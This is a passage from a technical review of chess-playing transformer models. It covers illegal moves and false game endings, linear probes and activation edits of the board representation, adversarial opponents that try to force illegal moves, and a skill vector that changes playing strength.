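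This differs slightly from giving every legal move equal probability. After 1.e4 e5, White has 29 legal moves with 12 pieces. The king has only one move, to e2, and the target gives it a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. Each of the five bishop moves gets 1/60, or 1.7%. The king move, which good players avoid, therefore gets five times the probability of the popular bishop move to c4.

With the new target, illegal moves per 10,000 fell for all three corpora of purposeful play, from 15 to 2 for Lichess-16M, from 23 to 9 for Stockfish-8M and from 360 to 329 for Millionbase-500k. The overlap of these models also rose at every stage of the game, which supports the explanation based on frequencies. The new target changed only the information about which moves were possible, and the positions stayed the same.

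For the random corpora, by contrast, the remedy increased illegal moves from 366 to 461 per 10,000 for Random-500k and from 86 to 138 for Random-2M, and made little difference for Random-10M. Random games already show the model a broad sample of legal moves, so the remedy had less to correct, but that doesn't explain why illegal moves increased. One possible reason is that the remedy gives extra weight to pieces with few moves. The king is often one of them, and its moves caused many of the errors that Toshniwal and colleagues recorded.

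The remedy has drawbacks. A chess program has to supply the legal moves at every step, so the model no longer learns the rules from game records alone. The model also stops learning which moves people prefer, and its perplexity on Lichess games rose from 2.16 to 5.92.

To improve legality while keeping the original moves, Frisoni and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning to their grandmaster models. Each model generated eight moves per position, and the training rewarded legal moves and gave partial credit to illegal ones whose notation was close to that of a legal move. The share of games without an illegal move rose for nine of the ten models.

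Blocking illegal moves during training works badly because the block removes them before the training program calculates the error, so the network isn't trained to give them low scores. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on a chess transformer that follows plain-language style instructions, reports that the blocked model never learned to suppress illegal moves itself and did worse once the block was removed.

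### Recognising the end of a game

No legal move exists after checkmate or stalemate, so the only correct continuation is the end-of-game marker. To recognize these positions, a model has to rule out every king move, block and capture. Balogh and Jelasity tested their models on 10,000 games that end in checkmate and 1,000 that end in stalemate. A model passed a game only if it predicted the marker after the final move and nowhere earlier.

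| Corpus | Next-token training | Even spread over legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 18.7% | 16.9% |
| Random-2M | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Random-10M | 68.1% | 69.6% |
| Millionbase-500k | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Stockfish-8M | 25.1% | 27.4% |
| Lichess-16M | 31.2% | 61.4% |

The source of the games matters a great deal here. With next-token training, two million random games gave a better result than eight million engine games or sixteen million human games. At half a million games, the model trained on random games scored almost 15 points higher than the one trained on human games, although their legal-move rates were nearly identical.

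Resignations may lower the scores, since they put the marker in positions where play could continue. Balogh and Jelasity consider them less important than the nature of the games, because the Stockfish corpus has no early endings and its model still recognised only a quarter of the final positions. But resignations do seem to matter for Lichess. With the even-spread target, which removes early endings, the Lichess model's score doubled (right-hand column), while the Stockfish model's hardly changed. Millionbase probably has too few games that end under the rules, only about 28,000, and its model never passed once the early endings were removed.

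Balogh and Jelasity let each model play both sides after a short opening from its own corpus. With next-token training, 43% of the Lichess model's games broke down through an illegal move or a false ending, compared with 32% for Stockfish-8M and 26% for Random-10M. False endings also help to explain these failures. A rate of 15 illegal moves per 10,000 should spoil only about 19% of games, even over 140 further moves. In a similar test, in which a program corrected White's illegal moves, most of the Lichess model's failures were false endings.

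The models trained on an even spread did much worse on their own, failing in 92% to 97% of games. The Lichess version failed in 92% despite its 99.98% legal-move rate. These models are no more likely to choose a winning move than any other, so their games can easily run past 150 single moves, the length of the longest game in any of the corpora. Beyond that length, those trained on large corpora suddenly became unreliable.

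## Whether the model uses the board that a probe reads

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about the board, but not that the model uses this information to choose moves. Later layers might ignore it and rely on something else, such as common patterns in the recent moves.

To test whether a model uses the board that a probe reads, researchers have edited that board in the activations and checked whether the model's moves change to match. They have also checked whether the model makes illegal moves when the probe's board is wrong. In chess, the first test suggests that the model uses the board, but the second suggests that it mostly doesn't.

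### Deleting a piece from the activations

Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. A change to the stream at one layer can therefore affect the computation in every later layer. Karvonen used this to delete pieces from the boards of the two Lichess models, in four steps:

1. The model picks a move, for example the pawn on c2 to c3.
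2. Karvonen takes the direction that the c2 probe uses for "my pawn" and subtracts it from the stream at several layers. In symbols, x′ = x − αp, where x is the list of activations, p is the probe's direction scaled to length one, and α sets the size of the edit.
3. The written game stays the same, so the moves still imply a pawn on c2.
4. The edited model produces five moves at temperature 1, and Karvonen checks them against a board without the pawn.

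The table gives the results for 5,000 positions.

| Model | Altered board, no edit | Altered board, with edit | Original board, no edit | Original board, with edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 40.5% legal | 92.0% | 99.9% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | 41.0% legal | 90.4% | 99.8% | 81.8% |

Without an edit, about 60% of the moves are illegal on the altered board, usually because the model moves the piece that is no longer there. The edit removes 87% of these illegal moves in the 16-layer model and 84% in the 8-layer model.

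Subtracting the direction seems to make later layers treat the piece's square as empty. If it only made the model less likely to move that piece, the model would move another piece instead, and most such moves are legal on both boards. But in the 16-layer model, 92.0% of moves were legal on the altered board and only 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece gone. For the 8-layer model the minimum is 8.6%. In Karvonen's example, a queen moves from d3 to c2, where the pawn used to stand. The unedited models make almost no moves that are illegal on the original board.

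The edits are imprecise, which may explain the remaining illegal moves. After the c2 pawn disappears from the probe's reading, the other pawns also become less distinct. When Karvonen searched for the best α in each position separately, about 98% of moves were legal, but this is an upper limit because the search used the outcome to choose α. Karvonen also tried to calculate the size of the edit in advance. If P is the probe's direction for the piece and V is the direction of the edit, subtracting s·V lowers the probe's score from A·P to A·P − s(V·P). Setting that equal to a target t gives

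s = (A·P − t) / (V·P)

With a target of −10, this worked slightly worse than using the same α everywhere.

According to Karvonen, the same techniques had given poor results on the Othello model trained on human games. The chess results show that such edits can work on a model trained only on human play.

### A second editing study, with controls

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Sukthankar and colleagues, 2026) compared the probe's direction with a random one, which Karvonen had not done. It used a 12-layer model trained on Lichess games in UCI notation. Subtracting the probe's direction raised the total probability of next tokens that could form part of a legal move on the altered board from 41.0%, almost the same as in Karvonen's models without an edit, to 88.8%. The probe's direction left the model's top choice unchanged in only 0.05%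 of cases, compared with 98.75% for a random direction of the same length, so the size of the change can't explain its effect.

This score is weaker evidence than Karvonen's comparison of two boards. In UCI, an edit that only blocked the token for the starting square would leave most of the remaining probability on legal moves. One example from Davis and colleagues is harder to explain this way. After 1.e4 d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to moving White's e4 pawn, which can capture on d5. They edited only Black's pawns, putting the d5 pawn back on d7 and moving the e7 pawn to e5, where it blocks White's pawn. The probability of moving the e4 pawn fell to almost nothing, and the probability of moving the d2 pawn rose to 76%. The edit did not touch the e4 square, so in this one example the later layers must have combined information about several squares.

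Edits worked worst for black queens on White's back rank, especially on a1. Davis and colleagues suspect this is because black pawns promote there and promotions are rare in the training games. If so, the corpus affects how well edits work on particular pieces and squares, even when average probe accuracy is high.

They also tried edits based on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns, without labels for the pieces, to describe the activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. A probe trained on these features classified up to 88% of squares correctly, compared with 95% for a probe trained directly on the activations. Yet edits made through the autoencoder left only about 41% of the probability on legal tokens, practically the same as no edit. The direct probe's edits worked in the same model, so this failure is better evidence of a problem with the autoencoder's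 directions than of the model not using a board. It also shows that a direction can predict the board fairly well and still have almost no effect on the moves.

Random directions are a fairly weak control, as *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows for a different chess transformer. The paper examines how a 270-million-parameter model represents absolute pins, in which a piece can't leave a line because it shields its own king. Changing the activations along the pin direction altered the model's evaluation of positions, but a nearly perpendicular direction, for the broader pattern of a king in line with a bishop, rook or queen, had a larger effect. The recommended move also rarely changed in the pin experiment. A comparable control for board edits would delete a different piece, or the same piece from a neighbouring square. Neither chess editing study reports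 such a control, although checking moves against one particular altered board partly serves the same purpose.

### Different move orders, same position

White can bring out both knights in either order and reach the same position:

`g1f3 g8f6 b1c3`

`b1c3 g8f6 g1f3`

When two move sequences lead to the same position, the same moves are legal after both, so a model that works from a board should have similar activations for the two. Davis and colleagues took 200,000 move sequences, kept every position that at least ten of them reached, and compared the activations at the last token by cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

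Move sequences that led to the same position had more similar activations than unrelated sequences, and the difference grew with depth, from 0.04 before the first layer to 0.24 after layer 1, 0.54 after layer 7 and 0.70 after layer 12. Davis and colleagues conclude that the activations depend on the position and not on the moves that led to it.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Two move orders that lead to the same position usually contain the same moves, so even a network that only averaged its input tokens would show some of this similarity. The positions that ten sequences share are also probably mostly from early in the game. A better comparison would use sequences of equal length that share nearly all their moves but end in slightly different positions. Davis and colleagues also give only the difference from unrelated sequences, so readers can't tell how close the activations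 are to identical. Balogh and Jelasity take their own models' sudden failures in very long games as a sign that those models depend on more than the position.

### Evidence from six corpora that the board goes unused

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the probe's board has no causal role in next-token prediction. Their first test compares the gradients of the probe's error and the next-token error at the last layer, averaging over 10,000 games from each corpus. The gradient of an error is the direction in which a change to the activations would increase that error fastest. If the two tasks depended on the same information, one might expect the gradients to overlap. The distance in the table is one minus the cosine similarity, so 1 means perpendicular.

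In the second test, an opponent playing White always chooses the legal move that leads to the largest probe error. The attack success rate is the share of games in which the model then makes an illegal move. Balogh and Jelasity checked whether these illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. If the model made them because it was using a wrong board, many should have been legal on that board.

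| Corpus | Gradient distance, ordinary training | Gradient distance, trained with a probe | Illegal moves that fit the probe's board, ordinary training | Illegal moves that fit the probe's board, trained with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 0.989 | 0.982 | 38.6% | 36.5% |
| Random-2M | 0.990 | 0.988 | 27.9% | 10.7% |
| Random-10M | 0.989 | 0.992 | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Millionbase-500k | 0.984 | 0.975 | 30.5% | 25.8% |
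| Stockfish-8M | 0.978 | 0.989 | 18.1% | 3.4% |
| Lichess-16M | 0.966 | 0.990 | 19.3% | 2.3% |

The gradients are almost perpendicular for every corpus. Under ordinary training, about four in five of the Lichess model's illegal moves were also illegal on the probe's board, so reading the board wrongly can't have caused them. The shares for the two smallest corpora are higher, but those probes get six to ten squares wrong per board, so some illegal moves will fit the probe's board by chance. (Balogh and Jelasity's text describes the last two columns as moves that are illegal on the probe's board, but their caption says "legal", and only the caption fits their conclusion.)

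The attack was also less effective than playing random legal moves. Against the models trained on random games, it succeeded in 88.6% of games for Random-500k, 77.9% for Random-2M and 54.1% for Random-10M, while random moves succeeded in 95.4%, 85.4% and 67.3%. For Lichess, the attack succeeded in about 6% of games and random moves in 10.7%. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with LLaMA-style networks, a newer transformer design, and the attack did worse than random moves on all six corpora. The attack did achieve its immediate aim, since the probe made many more errors than on ordinary games.

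Training with a probe also had little effect on play. Adding the probe's error to the training objective made the board almost perfectly readable for the four largest corpora, but the legal-move rate fell slightly for all six, for example from 99.85% to 99.83% for Lichess. An opponent playing random moves succeeded slightly more often against the Random-10M and Stockfish models trained this way, and slightly less often against the Lichess model.

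Training with a probe appeared to help when Balogh and Jelasity started games with 60 random warm-up moves (30 by each side). The random opponent's success rate against the Lichess model was 49.5% after ordinary training and 34.3% after training with a probe. The other four opponents also did worse against the model trained with a probe. Balogh and Jelasity ran this test only on Lichess models, with one network for each kind of training, so it isn't clear whether the benefit would appear with other corpora or in a repeated run.

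Balogh and Jelasity's last comparison is less informative. They used the 1% threshold again, this time to compare a model's moves with the legal moves on the probe's board. The two sets differed considerably, even when the probe's board was almost perfect. But the threshold leaves out many legal blunders, so the sets would differ even if a model trained on strong play used its board perfectly.

### Middle layers and the last layer

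The two bodies of evidence mostly concern different layers. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, while the successful edits mainly changed earlier ones. Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer model, using a larger α. The table gives the share of moves that were legal on the altered board.

| Layer edited | Legal moves | Difference from no edit, in percentage points |
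|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

The figure is 41.0% with no edit, so editing the last layer had almost no effect. After that layer, the network only rescales the activations and converts them into a score for each token, so no later layer can compute which moves would be legal with a piece missing. Subtracting a probe direction there changes the scores only if it overlaps with the directions that produce them. The nearly perpendicular gradients suggest that this overlap is small, which agrees with the editing result.

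Editing the first two layers made the moves worse than no edit. The network has probably not computed much of the board by then, so a large change disrupts its later computation without cleanly removing a piece. Davis and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their edits worked best in layers 3 to 7 of 12 and became less effective after that. Their probes were most accurate in layers 7 and 8, and still classified 94% of squares correctly in layer 12. They conclude that late edits fail because the network has already used the board. The board can stay readable because each layer adds to the residual stream and need not erase what is already there.

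Othello models show the same dependence on depth. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu reported that their models used the board only in certain layers and at certain game lengths. In *MetaOthello* (2026), Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained an 8-layer model on two versions of Othello with the same rules but different tokens for the squares. Rotating the activations from one version made the model predict the correct moves in the other version's tokens when the rotation was applied at any of the first seven layers, but not at layer 8.

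In another experiment, Chawla and colleagues trained a model on two games that differ in which discs a move flips. Changing the activations at layer 5 shifted the predicted moves towards one game's rules, but barely changed how accurately a probe could read that game's board from later layers.

This would explain most of Balogh and Jelasity's results. An opponent that increases the probe's error at the last layer may only be finding positions where little of the board is still readable at that layer, even though the middle layers represented it well. Training with a last-layer probe rewards the network for keeping the board readable through the last layer, but the network could do this without changing how the earlier layers choose moves. If this explanation is right, attacking a probe in the middle layers should cause more illegal moves, and training with a probe there should help more.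 Balogh and Jelasity did not test either prediction.

The gradient comparison has another limitation, which would apply at any layer. A gradient reflects the errors that remain after training. Squares that the probe reads correctly and confidently contribute almost nothing to the probe's gradient, and much of the next-token gradient comes from uncertainty about which of several good moves a player chose. The two gradients could therefore be nearly perpendicular even if the model used the board to rule out illegal moves.

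The layer explanation doesn't fully account for the illegal moves. When the last-layer board is correct and the model still plays an illegal move, the middle layers probably had the board right too, because the last layer gets its information from them. The model may represent the pieces' positions correctly and still apply the rules incorrectly, for example by failing to account for a pin. The models of Toshniwal and colleagues made errors of this kind, since they located pieces more reliably than they predicted legal destinations. The two bodies of evidence are compatible, because a model can use its board for most moves and still make illegal moves when the board is correct.

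### The missing comparison between corpora

No published study appears to have run the editing test on both an engine-trained and a human-trained model. Both chess editing studies used Lichess games. Balogh and Jelasity cover all six corpora, but only at the last layer, and their gradient distances differ too little between corpora to rank them. Lichess has the lowest distance under ordinary training, 0.966, which is an average cosine similarity of only 0.034.

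A fair editing test would have to account for how widely each model spreads its probability across moves. Deleting the piece that a model is about to move makes about 60% of the Lichess models' moves illegal. A model trained on random games spreads its probability far more widely, so deleting one piece would make a much smaller share of its moves illegal, and its legal-move rate on the altered board would be high even without an edit. Counting moves that are legal only on the altered board would be a better measure, provided that both models were tested on the same positions.

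## Opponents that try to force an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the six corpora by having simple programs play chess against each model and counting the games in which the model broke the rules.

The property they tested is soundness. Let L(s) again be the set of legal continuations after a sequence of moves s, and let m(s) be the continuation that the model produces. The model is sound if

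m(s) ∈ L(s) for every legal sequence s that has at least one legal continuation

The definition covers all legal games, including absurd ones, so a single counterexample disproves soundness, but even a long run of games without one can't prove it. Soundness is a weaker requirement than the overlap measure, since a model that could produce only one legal move in each position would be sound. Checking it also requires no probability threshold. Balogh and Jelasity chose this weaker goal partly because of theoretical results about learning from examples. No method is guaranteed to learn a language exactly from valid samples alone, even when its grammar is simple, but under reasonable assumptions a model can learn to produce only valid sequences.

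Soundness also depends on how the model picks its moves. With the same weights, a model could be sound if it always plays its most probable move but unsound if it samples.

### How a test game runs

1. The first ten single moves come from a game in the model's own training corpus. These are the warm-up moves.
2. The opponent takes over as White and plays a legal move.
3. The model replies as Black, using greedy decoding.
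4. If the reply is illegal, or if the model produces the end-of-game marker while Black still has a legal move, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise White moves again.

Greedy decoding always gives the same reply to the same moves, so most of the opponents would repeat the same game from a given opening. Balogh and Jelasity therefore used 1,000 different openings for each test. With 1,000 games, an attack success rate near 10% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, not counting variation between networks trained on the same corpus.

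Because the openings come from the training corpus, each model starts on familiar ground. The Lichess model begins from human openings and the random-game models from ten random moves. (Random warm-up moves, as in the earlier test of training with a probe, are much harder on the Lichess model.)

### Four ways to choose White's moves

The simplest opponent picks a legal move at random. Another plays the legal move to which the model gives the highest probability, so the model in effect plays both sides while a program corrects White's illegal moves. A third, introduced by Vafa and colleagues, plays the legal move with the lowest probability, which takes the game away from familiar play.

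The fourth opponent searches one reply ahead. For each legal White move a, it adds a to the game and finds the illegal reply b that the model considers most probable:

f(a) = max p(b | s, a), over all illegal replies b

It then plays the move with the highest f(a). In an invented example, the most probable illegal reply has a probability of 0.5% after a quiet pawn move, 2% after an exchange of queens and 30% after a bishop check, so the search opponent gives the check. The model may still reply legally, because a legal move could have a probability higher than 30%.

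The search doesn't plan beyond that one reply, so it may fail in games where an illegal move could have been forced. A variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies, instead of taking the largest, raised the success rate against the Lichess model from about 39% to 48%. A fifth opponent attacks the probe, but its results were weak, as described earlier.

### Success rates by corpus

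The table gives attack success rates under next-token training. The first three columns of figures are for the GPT-2 networks, attacked with the summing variant of the search. The last two are for the LLaMA-style networks, attacked with the basic search.

| Corpus | Random moves | Model's favourite move | Search, summing variant | Random moves, LLaMA | Basic search, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
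| Random-500k | 95.4% | 41.9% | 100.0% | 94.4% | 99.9% |
| Random-2M | 85.4% | 40.8% | 99.9% | 89.9% | 99.9% |
| Random-10M | 67.3% | 17.2% | 99.4% | 70.3% | 97.9% |
| Millionbase-500k | 82.3% | 51.3% | 100.0% | 85.3% | 99.8% |
| Stockfish-8M | 14.9% | 19.0% | 64.4% | 30.3% | 83.8% |
| Lichess-16M | 10.7% | 28.7% | 48.1% | 22.9% | 65.9% |

None of the models is sound. The basic search forced an illegal move from the GPT-2 networks in 99.6% of games for Random-500k, 99.9% for Random-2M and 97.2% for Random-10M.

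Opponents forced illegal moves far less often from the models trained on large human and engine corpora than from Random-10M, the model trained on ten million random games. Legal-move rates on ordinary games did not predict this difference. Random-10M and Lichess-16M had almost the same rate, but an opponent playing at random forced illegal moves from Random-10M six times as often as from Lichess-16M.

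Corpus size can't explain the whole difference. The Stockfish corpus has fewer games than Random-10M and about a third fewer tokens, but its model failed less often against both random moves and the search. The three large corpora rank in the same order with the LLaMA networks. However, the LLaMA model trained on Lichess failed twice as often against random moves as its GPT-2 counterpart, so the order is better established than the size of the gaps.

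With half a million training games, the source makes much less difference. The Millionbase model did somewhat better than the Random-500k model against random moves and somewhat worse against the moves it rated most likely itself. The search forced both models into an illegal move almost every time.

Models trained on more random games lasted longer, although the opponents' success rates were still close to 100%. The basic search needed an average of 21 single moves after the warm-up to finish a game against Random-500k, 28 against Random-2M and 52 against Random-10M. Random-10M therefore lasted about two and a half times as long as Random-500k.

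Playing the least probable move forced an illegal move less often than playing at random. It did so in 52% of games against Random-10M and in about 7% against Lichess-16M. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that most improbable moves are essentially random for the model. An unexpected move by White does not necessarily make Black's reply difficult, and one that gives away a queen may make it easier.

### Longer games give more chances to fail

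A model that wins quickly has fewer chances to break a rule. The Lichess model's games against random moves lasted only 50 single moves after the warm-up, and 11% of them ended in a failure. Most of the others must have ended under the rules, presumably because the model checkmated its random opponent. A model trained on random games has not learned to look for checkmate, and the Random-10M model's games against the same opponent lasted 107 moves on average.

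Dividing each success rate by half the average game length gives a rough failure rate per move made by the model. The next table shows these rates for the GPT-2 networks.

| Corpus | Average length, random moves | Failures per 100 model moves | Average length, favourite moves | Failures per 100 model moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 79.0 | 2.4 | 45.3 | 1.8 |
| Random-2M | 92.9 | 1.8 | 52.6 | 1.6 |
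| Random-10M | 106.5 | 1.3 | 46.7 | 0.7 |
| Millionbase-500k | 65.4 | 2.5 | 48.8 | 2.1 |
| Stockfish-8M | 51.8 | 0.6 | 72.4 | 0.5 |
| Lichess-16M | 50.4 | 0.4 | 84.8 | 0.7 |

Against random moves, the Lichess model's advantage over Random-10M shrinks from a factor of six to a factor of three, and Millionbase's advantage over Random-500k disappears. Game length also explains why Random-10M has a higher success rate than Lichess-16M when White plays the model's top-ranked moves. Lichess-16M's games were almost twice as long, and the two models failed about equally often per move.

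The calculation treats every move as equally risky, which is only roughly true. Very long games cause a separate problem, described below, and the models trained on random games are more likely to encounter it.

Game length is less likely to explain the results against the search opponent. That opponent usually forced the Random-10M model into an illegal move within about 26 of the model's own moves, well short of the length of an ordinary game.

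### Illegal moves and false endings

The success rates include both illegal moves and false endings, which Balogh and Jelasity also counted separately. The table gives each count as a share of all games, again for the GPT-2 networks with next-token training.

| Corpus | Random moves: illegal move | Random moves: false ending | Random moves: all failures | Favourite moves: illegal move | Favourite moves: false ending | Favourite moves: all failures |
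|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-500k | 60.9% | 25.1% | 95.4% | 27.2% | 14.1% | 41.9% |
| Random-2M | 29.8% | 35.6% | 85.4% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Random-10M | 9.3% | 16.4% | 67.3% | 6.0% | 9.2% | 17.2% |
| Millionbase-500k | 72.4% | 3.5% | 82.3% | 48.4% | 2.9% | 51.3% |
| Stockfish-8M | 12.1% | 1.1% | 14.9% | 4.5% | 13.6% | 19.0% |
| Lichess-16M | 4.9% | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% |

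The two kinds of failure often add up to less than the total, and the paper doesn't explain why. The shortfall is largest for Random-10M against random moves, where the parts add up to 25.7% and the total is 67.3%. It is small against the basic search, where 44.5% illegal moves and 50.2% false endings add up to 94.7%, compared with a total of 97.2%. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) released all 48 of their networks in *chess-models*, so other researchers could repeat the count.

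With that caution, separating illegal moves from false endings changes how the corpora compare. If only recorded illegal moves count, Random-10M falls between Lichess-16M and Stockfish-8M against random moves. Against the basic search, it made an illegal move in 44.5% of games, not far above the Lichess model's 39% for failures of every kind. Much of the apparent advantage of training on human games therefore seems to come from fewer false endings.

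However, the illegal-move figure for Random-10M is probably too favourable, because a game stops at the first failure, including a false ending. If a program had blocked the false endings and let play continue, the search opponent would have had more chances to force an illegal move.

Balogh and Jelasity write that in almost all cases, the vast majority of successful attacks produce illegal moves. Their counts support this for Random-500k and Millionbase-500k but not for Random-10M, where false endings outnumber illegal moves against four of the five opponents.

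The model's false endings more likely come from confusing check with checkmate, since resignations can't be the cause in random games. Its relatively good record on real endings suggests that it has learned to produce the end marker when the king is trapped. If it misses the only escape from a check, it will produce the marker too early, and an opponent that searches for illegal replies can steer towards such positions. The Stockfish model also produced false endings in 13.6% of games against its own top-ranked moves, although its corpus contains no early endings either.

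The attacks on the Lichess model are further evidence that resignations matter. False endings occurred in 21.2% of its games when White played the model's favourite moves, but in only 2.4% when White played at random. Balogh and Jelasity take the higher figure as a sign of some overfitting to the early endings in the corpus. Game length is consistent with this, since the games with favourite moves averaged about 95 single moves, including the warm-up, compared with 70 in the Lichess corpus. Many of them therefore continued past the point where people would have stopped.

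### Which rules the models break

Balogh and Jelasity also sorted the failures into seven categories. The model may

- try to move a piece from an empty square
- try to move an opponent's piece
- choose a piece that has no legal move, for instance because it is blocked or can't stop a check
- choose a movable piece but send it in a direction it can't go
- break another rule, such as by jumping over a piece or castling when that is not allowed
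- produce something that is not a move in UCI notation
- announce a false ending

Only the first two categories clearly point to a wrong board, since most of the others could also come from applying a rule badly. Pieces with no legal move and the mixed category of other rules were among the most common errors for every corpus. The search opponent caused a larger share of these rule-related errors than the other opponents did. This agrees with the earlier finding that most of the Lichess model's illegal moves were illegal even on the board that the probe read.

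Among the rule-related errors, models trained on random games mostly made illegal king moves, while those trained on large human and engine corpora mostly made illegal pawn moves. These are counts of errors, not error rates for each type of piece, so a piece that the model moves often will appear in them often. The counts therefore don't show that random games teach the king's rules badly or that good games teach the pawn's rules badly.

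The models trained to spread probability evenly over all legal moves had trouble mainly with king moves, even when they trained on human or engine games. Only the training target had changed, so the positions in the games can't explain the shift from pawns to kings. The shift more likely comes from which moves the models choose, because the even-spread target favours king moves, whereas strong players mostly avoid them until late in the game.

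### Past the length of the training games

The sudden failures beyond the training limit of 150 single moves also occur in these attacks, especially in models trained on large corpora with the even-spread target, and can distort comparisons between training targets. An opponent playing random moves forced an illegal move in 91% of games against the Lichess model with the even-spread target, compared with 11% after ordinary training. But the even-spread model's games lasted an average of 132 single moves after the warm-up, when only 140 remained before the limit, so most of them must have been legal almost to the end. The ordinary model usually finished its games long before the limit, so it rarely reached the point where these failures occur.

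For the same reason, game length is a poor measure of resistance to attack. Balogh and Jelasity report that the even-spread target made games up to nearly three times as long against the weaker opponents, and they take this as evidence that models learn the rules better with it. For the Lichess model, much of the increase comes from games that the ordinary model had already finished. The search opponent allows a fairer comparison for Random-10M, since it forced an illegal move in nearly every game with either target. Against that opponent, the even-spread target raised the average length from 52 moves to 81, a real improvement. For Random-500k, the average fell slightly, from 21 to 19.

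Balogh and Jelasity attribute the sudden failures to the models' reliance on more than the board position, but the cause may be narrower and lie in the network's design. GPT-2 adds a separate learned vector to each token according to its place in the sequence. A game of 150 moves takes just over 300 tokens, so the vectors for later places get no training from game records. Adding an untrained vector at the input could disrupt every later layer, even in a network that had tracked the board well until then.

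The LLaMA-style networks encode the distance between tokens by rotating the activations, so they do not need a separate vector for each place in the sequence. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that this is why these networks could produce legal moves beyond move 150, most clearly with the even-spread target. But they still found a strong bias towards the training length, so the untrained vectors are probably not the whole cause.

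Most of the LLaMA networks' errors came before the 150-move mark, and the Random-10M version still failed against random moves three times as often as the Lichess version. The length limit therefore can't account for all of the difference between the two corpora.

### When the model samples its moves

Greedy decoding hides illegal moves that have substantial probability but are never the most likely. If illegal moves have a total probability of 5% on every turn but the most likely move is always legal, a model that decodes greedily would never play an illegal move. If it instead sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, it would have only about an 8% chance of playing 50 turns without an illegal move (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08).

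Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attacks with the models drawing each token from the four most probable, using the same openings and averaging three runs. The random opponent's success rate more than doubled against the two most resistant models, from 10.7% to 24.6% for Lichess-16M and from 14.9% to 32.6% for Stockfish-8M. For Random-10M it rose only from 67.3% to 70.3%. The success rate of playing the least probable move against Random-10M rose from 52% to 94%. Those moves had apparently already been making illegal replies more probable, but not often the most probable.

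The basic search assumes that the model plays greedily, but it also worked when the model sampled its moves, succeeding in 65% of games against Lichess-16M, 79% against Stockfish-8M and 96% against Random-10M. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the search finds whole regions of the game where a model is unreliable, not just isolated positions where an illegal move happens to rank first.

With sampling, the Lichess model did not keep its advantage against every opponent. When White played the model's favourite moves, the Lichess model failed in 62% of games, compared with 32% for Random-10M and 26% for Stockfish-8M. The paper doesn't divide these failures by type, but false endings are the most likely cause, because they made up most of the Lichess model's failures against this opponent under greedy decoding. Sampling can also produce the end-of-game marker on any turn where the marker is among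 the four most probable tokens.

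## Unfamiliar positions and missing kinds of position

Nearly all of the attacks described so far began from openings in the model's corpus. Other experiments start a model from positions unlike any in its corpus, or remove one kind of position from the corpus before training. The model may then play badly, make illegal moves or fail to track the board correctly, and these failures can have different causes.

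### Playing strength after random moves

Karvonen had both Lichess models play Stockfish at level 0, its weakest setting, which is rated about 1300. Some games began normally, and others began after 20 random moves. Each score in the table comes from 5,000 games and counts a draw as half a win. The last two columns give the scores when Karvonen added a "skill vector" to the model's activations or subtracted it.

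| Model | Start of the game | Unedited | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers | After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers | After 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The unedited 16-layer model falls by more than 400 Elo points, from about 144 points stronger than its opponent to about 279 points weaker.

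Lopsided positions can't explain the 16-layer model's low score after random openings. Random moves often leave one side ahead by chance, but that should pull the score towards 50%, and the model fell far below that. Karvonen also ran a control with two settings of Stockfish, described in the discussion under the original blog post. Level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from normal openings and after 20 random moves, so random openings don't make every stronger player lose its advantage.

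Karvonen proposed that the drop occurred because the model was imitating weak players. It could also mean that the model had learned only surface patterns from familiar games and lost track of the board in unfamiliar positions.

### The skill probe and the skill vector

A game record that opens with 20 random moves looks like a game between beginners, so the best prediction of the next move is usually another weak move. A model could therefore play badly after such an opening even if it tracked the board perfectly.

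To test the idea, Karvonen trained a linear probe to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. The probe was right for 90.5% of players with the trained 16-layer model and 69.3% with an untrained network. Karvonen then ran the probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% as low-skill. This is modest evidence, because the probe has two possible answers and was fitted on ordinary games, so its output on games with random openings may not mean much.

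The skill vector gives a stronger test, because it changes the model's play. Karvonen made it in four steps:

1. Run the model on 2,000 games by highly rated players and 2,000 by low-rated players, and record its activations between turns 25 and 35.
2. Average the activations at each layer, separately for the two groups.
3. Subtract the low-skill average from the high-skill average. The result, v, is a list of 512 numbers for each layer.
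4. During play, add a small multiple of it to the activations, so that x′ = x + αv. For the 16-layer model, Karvonen used α = 0.1 in layers 11 to 15.

The arithmetic is the same as in the experiments that delete a piece from the activations. The vector comes from the middle of the game, but Karvonen applied it at every token. A vector built from the skill probe's directions did almost as well for the 16-layer model after random openings (42.2%) and less well for the 8-layer model (24.7%).

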